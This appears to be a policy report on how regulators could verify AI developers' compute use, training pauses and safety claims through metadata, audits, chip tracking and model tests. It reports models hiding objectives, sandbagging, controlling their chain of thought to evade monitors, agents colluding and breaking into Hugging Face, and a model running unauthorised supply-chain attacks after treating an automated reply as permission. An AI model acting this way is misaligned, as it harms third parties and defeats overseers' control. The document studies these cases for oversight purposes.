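| Chip-location checks | Where each chip is | Disputed | Conflicting statements from industry |
| Meters built into chips | The operations each chip performs | Requires R&D | Judgement |

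A developer determined to misreport could probably defeat any one of these checks, at least in part.

### Comparison with outside estimates

A regulator can start by comparing a developer's report with outside estimates of how many chips the developer has. A run of 2.7 × 10^26 operations in 90 days needs about 100,000 H100s at 35% utilisation. If outsiders estimated that the developer had only 30,000, either their estimate or the report would be badly wrong.

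The comparison requires nothing from the developer, but it rules out few possibilities for the largest companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. This run would have used less than 6% of them, so OpenAI could have carried out one five times as large.

Outside estimates are more useful for finding companies that have reported nothing. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million of the rest are in the total for China, and the other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

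Koopmanschap and Barten also report that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. A cluster of that size could pass the EU's threshold in about a month but would need most of a year to pass the threshold in the American state laws. Satellite images are therefore better for checking which developers the state laws might cover than which developers the EU's rules might cover.

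The paper's main conclusion is that finding hidden facilities will be the first part of enforcement to fail as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. Its argument is based on published figures and reasoning, and it leaves out legal and commercial obstacles.

Electricity meters could supplement satellite images, since utilities already measure how much power large sites use. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, drew about 150 kilowatts on average. A frontier run on 100,000 H100s would draw roughly 100 megawatts, enough for any utility to notice. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that a meter can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Nobody has published a study of how often this method would raise false alarms.

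### Records held by cloud providers

Cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses, for how long, how the chips are connected, and how much power and network capacity they use. They need this information for billing and for detecting fraud. A regulator could ask them for it without requiring anything new from the developer.

These records supply three of the four numbers in the hardware formula, all but utilisation. If a provider invoiced a developer for 100,000 H100s for 90 days, or 216 million chip-hours, the chips would have performed about 7.8 × 10^26 operations at full speed. Language model training usually achieves 20% to 60% utilisation, so the total was probably between 1.6 × 10^26 and 4.7 × 10^26. If the developer reported 0.9 × 10^26, just below the American threshold, that would imply utilisation of under 12%, and the regulator would have good reason to ask for an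 explanation.

Software can also recognise training from activity data. Researchers trained a classifier on records from an MIT computing cluster, and it identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using signals such as power consumption, network traffic and how busy the chips were. This is one of the few test results in the literature on checking compute, but it applies only where the operator cooperates.

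A classifier that is 95% accurate could still produce many false alarms. If 50 of a provider's 1,000 large jobs were AI training, and the classifier was right 95% of the time about each kind of job, about half of the jobs it flagged would not be AI training.

Providers could also watch for customers approaching a legal threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal in which each provider adds up a customer's chip-hours and raises a warning at set fractions of the threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. At 35% utilisation, a run takes about 79 million H100-hours to reach 10^26 operations, so a warning at half the threshold would come after about 40 million. The paper rates customer identity checks as near-term, mainly because providers would have to coordinate.

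Each provider can see only the chips it rents out. Provider records would cover much of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, because they rent almost all their chips. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI own most of the chips they train on, so the company reporting to the regulator also keeps the records.

### Auditors reading workload logs

A billing record shows how many chips a developer used but not what it used them for. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) proposes a method meant to help outsiders verify that a company has shifted compute away from making its models more capable.

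Each company would keep a database of all the compute it uses. Every entry would record the chip-hours, chip type and time window, along with other details that depend on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | User | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development (R&D) | The owner of the job | Code and datasets, the AI agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents it started in turn |
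| Serving customers | The customer's access key or login | Model, amount of text, transcript, and whether the text feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | An internal access key | The same, plus any AI research jobs that the model launched |
| Monitoring | The owner of the job | Model, amount of text, transcript, and the work being monitored |

The database would leave out transcripts for customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which the company does not store their text. AI agents now start some research jobs themselves, and the links between entries would let an auditor trace a training job back to the agent that launched it.

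#### From logs to shares

The company would next convert all its chip-hours into one unit, such as H100-equivalents. In Dean and Larsen's example log, one research job uses 96,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB200. If each chip is equivalent to 2.53 H100s, the job comes to about 243,000 H100-hours.

The ratios used to convert between types of chips affect the reported shares of compute. Suppose a company trains on Nvidia chips and serves customers on Google's, with 64% of its compute going to capabilities work and 19% to serving customers. If the ratio for Google's chips is 20% too high, the company will report about 62% and 22%. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their ratios so that others can spot such errors.

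People and AI systems would then classify the work. Dean and Larsen count compute as "capabilities" if it improves what the company's models can do at all, even if it also makes them safer. This includes experiments to improve algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training more capable models, and internal use of models for any of these purposes. The company would also estimate its idle compute, such as spare chips, downtime and new racks it is not yet using.

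The result would be a short list of percentages. Dean and Larsen give an illustration, which does not describe a real company:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% |

In their separate figures for a company that is slowing its capabilities work, capabilities R&D falls to 20% of compute, compared with 66% without a slowdown, and serving customers rises to 51%. The 66% is presumably the 64% plus the 2% for customer use that feeds back into training.

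A report like this would include the experiments and unreleased models that current rules don't cover, but it would not show how much compute any single model took.

#### Publication and audit

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the shares every two weeks, along with the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Each report would also describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used.

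The sample would catch large classification mistakes but could easily miss small ones. If a tenth of the compute in the non-capabilities category belonged elsewhere, the chance of finding at least one misfiled project among the 30 would be about 96%. If only a fiftieth did, the chance would be about 45%. Both figures assume that a reader could recognise a misfiled project from its description.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel where misreporting carries penalties. They would begin with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, since the state can penalise a company for not following its own framework. The maximum penalty is only $1 million per violation, so they would like companies to move quickly to financial disclosures or a regulation with stronger penalties. They expect a chief executive and board who risk making a false statement to check their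 company's figures more carefully.

A third-party auditor would then verify the report. This is the most intrusive of the checks that need no new hardware, because the auditor would see who ran which jobs, with what code and on what data. It goes further than the annual audits in Illinois, which cover compliance with the state's law.

#### How accurate the shares could be

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a real slowdown, because companies required to slow down would have strong reasons to understate their capabilities work. They claim that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even when companies have those incentives. This figure comes from their own analysis of how the system could fail, and no company appears to have tried the system with an outside auditor.

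With a 6% error, a regulator could still confirm a fall in capabilities work from 66% to 20%, but could not rule out a single big undisclosed training run. If the 6% refers to all of a company's compute, and the company has a million H100-equivalents, the error amounts to 60,000 chips. At 35% utilisation, those chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 55 days. The shares are therefore better suited to checking how a company divides its effort than whether it has disclosed every run. To check for undisclosed runs, a regulator would need a list of runs.

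#### Deciding what counts as capabilities work

Much also depends on how auditors classify research that has several purposes. For example, making a model follow instructions more reliably could make it both safer and more useful to customers. Dean and Larsen admit that the line between capabilities research and other research is hard to define precisely and that there are many edge cases. They think its exact position matters little as long as research classified as non-capabilities can't greatly improve the company's models. But auditors would have to judge whether that condition is met, and a company knows much more about its own research than they do.

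AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) suggests a way to avoid some of these judgements. Under one of its options, companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research. Third-party auditors, with access like that of a privileged employee, would check these shares. Companies would also have to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that did capabilities research under the safety heading would then bear the full cost of work that also benefited its competitors.

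AI Futures Project acknowledges that companies might avoid using their best methods in safety experiments they have to publish, which would make the research less relevant to their most advanced models. It therefore suggests starting with a floor of about 5% for safety research.

It also calls for auditors to measure capabilities directly, for instance with Epoch AI's index, and to adjust the floors if progress is too fast. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures in November on how the perplexity of its pre-trained models had improved over time, and suggested that others do the same so that the industry could track its pace. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Nobody would have to classify research to use this measure, but companies would still be reporting their own results, and the figures would miss gains from post-training.

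### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism that shows whether they have reached a prohibited country, with China the main concern. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would have the Commerce Department choose among several kinds of mechanism, including periodic on-site audits or inventories (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

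Another option is to ping the chip from a server at a known place and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. The ping does not reveal what the chip is computing.

The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether chip tracking is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them. His account comes from an interview in MIT Technology Review, relayed by Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never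 put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on chip sales to China. House and Senate leaders had already approved, and his was the last approval needed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. She reports, citing unnamed people, that the text had changed little. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has done every year for half a century.

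In the March version of the bill, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, so the deadline would fall around the end of 2027. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, thinks that is too long. She also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, whereas nuclear inspectors can arrive at short notice. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia has said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips.

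The bill would do little to check American developers' reports, because it covers only chips in foreign countries and most of the largest known sites are in the United States. It would help AI regulators by limiting how many chips go missing. If regulators could track every new chip from the factory to its data centre, Koopmanschap and Barten argue, they would only have to search for chips sold before tracking began. Tracking is feasible because very few companies make the most advanced chips and their components.

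### Meters built into chips

A meter inside the chip would count the operations as the chip performed them, so a regulator would no longer have to take the developer's word for its utilisation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes three designs:

- **Existing counters.** Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, memory accesses and power use. Reading these counters would be the cheapest option, and together with billing records it would supply all four numbers in the hardware formula. But Nvidia designed them for debugging, and they have little protection against tampering.
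- **Small security blocks across the chip.** Each block would keep an allowance that falls as the chip works, and would stop the chip when the allowance ran out. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion.
- **A separate "guarantee processor".** This processor would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure and monitor all instructions and data passing to and from the AI chip. It would be easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but it would also be a single point of failure, and nobody has published its effect on the chip's speed.

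The paper recommends existing counters for regulation within one country, where companies mostly cooperate, and enclosed processors where governments need more assurance. It argues that the standard should be that tampering is detectable, as in nuclear inspections, because no chip can be completely tamper-proof.

The paper cites an estimate that new hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. If chip makers started in January 2027, enough would be in use some time between mid-2032 and the beginning of 2035.

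Governments that don't trust one another would probably need more than meters. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime in which inspectors have continuous physical access to monitored sites, with tamper-proof cameras and separate devices that measure power and network traffic. Inspectors could also rerun a declared workload to check that the developer described it truthfully. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this regime to be enough to control known sites, but no one has tried it on a frontier developer.

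In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the US government speed up the development of verification technology now. They are unsure whether slowing AI progress would do more good than harm, but they argue that their preferred way of slowing it would be impossible to implement without preparation.

### OpenAI's training pauses

A developer that announces a pause in training is making a claim about how it used its chips between two dates. A regulator should be able to check that claim from run metadata without testing the model. OpenAI announced two such pauses in 2026.

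On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it carried out smaller training runs and evaluations. In September, OpenAI added that the pause "did not halt all research".

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent got around internet restrictions during training. OpenAI stopped that run and then decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The pause was to last until OpenAI had confirmed its fix and done more security testing. OpenAI disclosed on 23 October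 that it had resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

#### What outsiders could confirm

Outsiders could confirm that OpenAI had made these statements, but little else. Satellite images can't show whether a site is training a model or answering customers' questions. OpenAI's cloud providers could have seen its rented chips go idle, but they would have seen no drop in use if OpenAI had moved the chips to other work.

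No outside organisation appears to have publicly verified either pause. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot project earlier in 2026 and found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they said in October that they had not verified the fixes.

Even the dates are uncertain. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it had resumed "11 days" after the September pause began. Counting back 11 days from 1 October gives 20 September, the day of the incident. But an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), dates the decision to pause to Friday 25 September, and OpenAI says it paused the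 other work after stopping the first run. The wider pause may therefore have lasted six to 11 days.

The first pause is harder to date. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI shut down a service it used for training on 20 July and later resumed some of the work. If the two-week pause began then, it ended well before the announcement on 18 August.

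#### What metadata would have shown

Reports like those Dean and Larsen propose might have settled the length of the September pause. Suppose OpenAI normally spent 64% of its compute on capabilities R&D and cut that share to 20% during the pause. A report covering 20 September to 3 October would then have shown an average of about 29% if the pause lasted 11 days and about 45% if it lasted six. The difference is much larger than a six-point error.

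The pause may have affected far less of OpenAI's compute, because it applied only to the most capable models. If capabilities R&D had fallen from 64% to 54%, the two averages would have been 56% and 60%, a difference too small to detect with a six-point error.

The August pause would have been harder to check. It covered one kind of training on one group of models, so OpenAI could have used the same chips for other capabilities research, and the published shares might not have changed. An auditor would have needed to examine individual jobs. Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, entries for R&D work list code and datasets but not the model, so the auditor would also have had to work out which jobs belonged to the paused models.

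A narrower request would suit both cases better. OpenAI could have given a regulator a list of the models and activities each pause covered, and when each affected run stopped and restarted. An auditor could then have looked for chip-hours logged to those runs in between. The list would contain only run milestones and model names, far less than a full log of the company's work. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) also include reviews of compute logs among their checks on a pause, and compare this kind of verification to a tax audit. They stress that an auditor needs a clear rule to check against, and a phrase like "our most capable models" is too vague.

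A complete pause would be the simplest to verify. AI Futures Project's strictest option would require companies to stop improving their models altogether, and one way to enforce this would be to let them use their compute only to serve customers. An auditor would then treat any other substantial use as a violation and would not have to decide which research improves capabilities.

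## What tests, documents and model internals add

An auditor can check how a developer used its chips by reading the logs, but has to examine the model to find out what the training produced. How much the auditor finds depends on the access the developer gives. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Samuel Marks and colleagues, March 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment that tested this.

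### Anthropic's blind auditing experiment

The researchers trained a language model to pursue an objective that it would not admit to. They first gave it invented documents describing flaws in reward models, then rewarded it for exploiting some of those flaws. The resulting model gave the answers it had learned reward models prefer, even when users wouldn't want them, such as recipes with chocolate where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained it to conceal this objective.

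Four teams who knew nothing about the objective or the training then searched the model for anything worrying. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth team didn't find it when it could only converse with the model through an interface, much as a customer would.

The result doesn't show which kind of access made the difference, because the successful teams had both and used them to read the model's activations, prompt it in unusual ways and search the training data. Four teams is also a small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access.

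*AI Deception* (2025), a survey of research on deceptive models, similarly divides auditing methods into analysis of training data, outputs and internals. It describes combining the three as a largely unsolved problem.

### Later experiments

#### Models that hide their abilities

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran an auditing game with a harder target: sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). A sandbagging model could pass a capability evaluation and still be dangerous.

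A red team fine-tuned five models, and a blue team of three or four people had to work out which ones were sandbagging. Two of the models performed worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, which the red team had added to confuse the blue team.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly labelling all three normal ones as sandbagging. In the second phase it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It then classified two correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

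Training was still the most useful tool. The researchers restored the full performance of both sandbagging models by training each on a single correct answer to a question from the test. The same method sometimes improved the normal models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. That matters less to a regulator who only wants to know what a model can do, because the higher score shows that either way.

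The red team directly trained models to underperform, as a malicious developer might. Taylor and colleagues think models that learn to sandbag by accident could be easier to catch, or harder if they actively resist. They had one blue team and ten models, five of them from a practice round, so they could not estimate how often their methods would succeed.

#### AI agents as auditors

Human teams can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers have since given the job to AI agents, which can repeat it as often as needed. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 test models built from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. The researchers made four versions for each behaviour,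 planting it through either example conversations or documents describing it, and using either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess.

An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, questioned each test model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. The researchers measured how often one of the guesses was right, first when the agent had an ordinary chat interface and then when it had one additional tool at a time.

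| Additional tool | What it needs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes many varied texts for the test model to continue | Outputs | 58.0% |
| A helper model that gets the test model to write the user's side of many conversations | Outputs | 53.2% |
| A helper model that writes many opening words for the test model's answers | Outputs | 51.6% |
| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | Internals | 22.3% |

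The best tools used only the model's outputs, but they required control over the exact format of the text the model receives, which many commercial interfaces don't allow. A regulator with an ordinary customer account would probably be closer to the first row of the table.

Tools that use activations helped with some of the easier models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but lowered it by almost four percentage points for models with the stronger training. On the hardest version, which combined example conversations with the stronger training, no tool of any kind beat the ordinary chat interface by more than 2.1 points.

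These results seem to contradict Anthropic's experiment, where only the team limited to outputs failed. One possible reason is that none of the tools in *AuditBench* gave the agent the real training data. The agent was also a weak investigator. It ignored one of its tools in two-thirds of the runs where that tool was available, and it often misread good evidence.

#### How little compute a hidden behaviour takes

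Planting these behaviours took almost no compute. For the versions based on example conversations, Sheshadri and colleagues trained each model for one pass over 6,000 transcripts. If a transcript averages 2,000 tokens, the parameter method gives about 5 × 10^18 operations for this training, compared with about 6 × 10^24 for training a model of this size on 15 trillion tokens. The extra training therefore added less than a millionth to the total. All 56 models would have had practically the same compute figure, as would a harmless model from the same base.

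### What model internals have revealed

Researchers often use two tools to read activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to recognise one thing in them, such as deception. A sparse autoencoder separates the activations into many features, which researchers label by the kind of text that triggers each one.

In the AISI game, linear probes picked up signs of deception in a sandbagging model on many tasks. Neither the model's transcripts nor careful prompting had revealed these signs. However, the red team had planted double negatives that also set off the probes in normal models. The blue team could not tell true alarms from false ones, so it relied too heavily on transcripts.

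A sparse autoencoder also helped with an *AuditBench* model that was biased against AI regulation. The agent identified the bias in one of 16 attempts using only chat, and in eight with the autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government. But it succeeded in 15 with two of the tools that used only the model's outputs.

Accurate readings of a model's internals do not always help, and some readings are wrong. One model had learned to cheat on programming tasks by writing code that did no more than pass the tests. The autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and never found the cheating. When researchers changed activations to make the models more honest, the models often confessed to misbehaviour that the researchers had not planted and that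 the models did not show.

Results also depend on how researchers make the test models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models for medical use and had an AI agent look for them. One tool for reading activations revealed less in gender-biased models that had kept more of their general chatbot quality, but more in race-biased models that were more accurate in their medical field. The paper argues that researchers should judge such tools by what they reveal beyond a model's outputs, since anyone allowed to read its activations could almost certainly question it too.

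A reading of a model's internals is better treated as a reason for further tests than as a finding in itself. Such readings may still become more important, because models' outputs are becoming less informative. Developers monitor a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to underperform without getting caught, the monitors did not detect it. OpenAI concluded that developers need auditing methods that examine more than the chain of thought. It had already added classifiers that read activations to GPT-5.6's safeguards, to detect users seeking help with cyberattacks.

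### GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model's capabilities determine which safeguards it needs. A model at the High level needs them before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

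OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. On 7 August 2026, it announced that Astra's preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out Critical, and on 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating. The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) comes entirely from tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better than Sol on the new version too, and found two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke into a well-protected browser and operating system.

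A compute report would have drawn attention to Astra for a different reason, the size of its training run. According to Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet that cites Fortune, OpenAI pre-trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, its largest cluster to date. If these were Blackwell chips running at 35% utilisation, the run would have passed 10^26 operations in about 13 days.

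A regulator could have guessed from those facts that Astra would be among the most capable models, but could not have worked out that it was so good at finding software flaws, or which side of the Critical threshold it was on. Even OpenAI, with full access, took more than three weeks to confirm the rating after suspecting it.

#### Outside tests of the same model

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra did better than Sol on the easy, medium and hard challenges in Irregular's own cyber benchmark, but left most of the medium and hard ones unsolved. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category. A regulator who saw only the perfect score on ExploitBench might have assumed that Astra could solve nearly everything.

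AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers tests of both models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the network and expected it to withstand every model released in 2026.

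AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the publicly available versions. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI, however, believes the models can probably do more than they did in its tests.

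AISI has also shown that raising an agent's compute limit changes both its measured capability and how fast the frontier appears to move. To interpret a test result, a regulator therefore needs test metadata, including the compute allowed per attempt, the number of attempts and whether the safeguards were on.

### Two tests of Astra's restraint

A government also wants to know whether a model stays within the limits that people set for it. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date", partly because of a test based on the Hugging Face attack in July. In the test, models worked on very hard cyber tasks and could try to compromise the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks.

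Four weeks later, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) ranked the models in the opposite order. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target relies on. AISI gave each model a cyber evaluation and checked whether it attacked software outside the scope of the test. Another AI model simulated every response from the outside world.

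| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: tried to compromise the surrounding systems | 0% | 56% | Not given |
| AISI: completed a supply-chain attack outside the scope | 29.2% | 6.3% | 0% |

Both organisations ran these tests without the safeguards that normally block such behaviour. Both results can be correct because the tests gave the models different opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI modelled its test on an attack it already knew about, and it had emphasised staying within scope when training Astra. On 9 September it revised the system card to explain how the test related to that training and to add that finding no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

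AISI's transcripts show how Astra went wrong, which the percentages don't. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The two older models never asked. AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally attacked other systems.

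AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed that the environment was simulated. AISI thinks similar behaviour is possible outside a simulation but did not estimate how likely it is. Regulators could not tell from Astra's compute total and training dates which test better predicted its behaviour.

### What the safety documents contain

OpenAI's Astra system card describes security measures that a regulator couldn't learn about from a compute report or by testing the model through an interface. OpenAI encrypts saved copies of the model, monitors all internal work in which Astra uses tools, and requires the model to pass alignment tests before staff can use it. It also paused any work that didn't meet the new rules until that work complied.

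The card also reports that, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often for Astra as for Sol. But the card's section on data and training is general and doesn't give Astra's compute, training dates or chips. Safety documents like this would complement run metadata but not replace it.

A regulator has to rely on the developer's judgement of which results to include and how to describe them. OpenAI published the card on 3 September and revised it on 9, 22 and 29 September. Among other changes, it corrected scores for a health benchmark that it had run with the wrong settings and removed a chart that it thought was confusing. OpenAI deserves credit for the corrections, but a regulator who kept only the first version would have had some wrong figures. The card's claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol was also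 harder to assess before AISI published its own test.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August, and METR published an independent investigation. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them, not to steal the answers.

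A compute report would have shown none of this, because the agents were taking a test, not training a model. The evaluation would also have been hard to spot in OpenAI's overall chip usage. Suppose each of the 1,200 agents wrote 50 tokens a second using a model with 10^12 active parameters. At two operations per parameter for each token, they would need 1.2 × 10^17 operations a second. That would occupy about 1,200 H100s at 10% utilisation, less than 0.1% of OpenAI's estimated stock at the end of 2025. Reading the incoming messages would take more chips, but even ten times as many would be under 1% of the stock.

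The useful information was in the agents' messages and written reasoning. De Mooy argues that important capabilities increasingly come from several models interacting, so reviews of individual models miss them. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, a test of a single agent would not have shown hundreds of them cooperating.

AISI had a similar incident during its own cyber tests. It found 19 cases of agents acting beyond the limits of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was involved in 17 cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in two. AISI found them by scanning the transcripts automatically and having experts read them. It stopped all related runs within an hour of the first alert.

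Transcripts are also limited as evidence. Every model AISI has tested for cheating on evaluations has tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit it when asked and often did not mention it in their chain of thought. METR's conclusion about the agents' motives is therefore less certain than its count of their messages.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two main reasons why OpenAI adopted stricter safeguards during training, and neither came from run metadata. They were the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might be Critical.

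### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to the same kind of behaviour AISI had found in GPT-6 Astra.

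The version number suggests that GPT-6.1 shares its pre-training with GPT-6 Astra, though OpenAI may have done more than that. If the two models do share pre-training, a compute report would have shown a total slightly higher than Astra's, with nothing to indicate that the newer version was less safe to release. The EU might not have received a new notification either, since later training counts towards the original model.

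The public learned of GPT-6.1's failed tests from a newspaper, and the American state laws would not necessarily have helped. They don't require a transparency report for a model that is never released. The confidential summaries of risks from internal use might have covered GPT-6.1, but only if OpenAI had assessed those risks and chosen to mention the failed tests.

### The four kinds of information compared

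The table compares the four kinds of information on the five questions from the first section. The last three rows cover their costs and how much they expose trade secrets.

| | Run metadata | Safety documents | Test results | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is training at frontier scale, and where? | Good, if reports include the site and every large run | Partial, since documents often appear only at release | Nothing about a run still under way | Nothing about other runs or companies |
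| Which models are likely to be among the most capable? | A rough answer before training ends | The developer's own forecast | The best answer, but only after training | Little beyond what tests show |
| What dangerous things can a model do? | Almost nothing | The developer's own findings | The best evidence, but only a minimum | Can expose hidden abilities, especially if testers can train the model |
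| Does it behave, and is it guarded, as the developer says? | Nothing | The only full description of internal security | Good for the situations tested, but tests can disagree | Useful leads, with many false alarms |
| Are the developer's statements true? | Checkable in part against outside estimates and billing records | Weak alone, because the developer writes them | Strong when outsiders run the tests | Potentially strong, especially with the training data |
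| Cost to the developer | Low, mostly figures it already has | Moderate, for writing and updating | High, in staff time and possible delay | Highest, because it must also guard against theft |
| Cost to the regulator | Low | Moderate, for reading and follow-up questions | High to design, often cheap to repeat | High, and the answer may still be wrong |
| Exposure of trade secrets | Some, about costs and release plans | Moderate, though companies can redact | Little about how the model works | Almost everything |

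AISI took five months to build the Zero Energy test, but a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra then took about 15 hours and $168 of tokens. Using model internals took more effort per model in AISI's sandbagging game, where the blue team spent 240 person-hours on five models and still misjudged three.

The ratings for internals come mostly from small models in which researchers had planted a behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such models may be easier to audit than ones that develop an unwanted behaviour gradually during ordinary training. The table may therefore rate internals too highly, although better tools could change this.

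### Metadata arrives first

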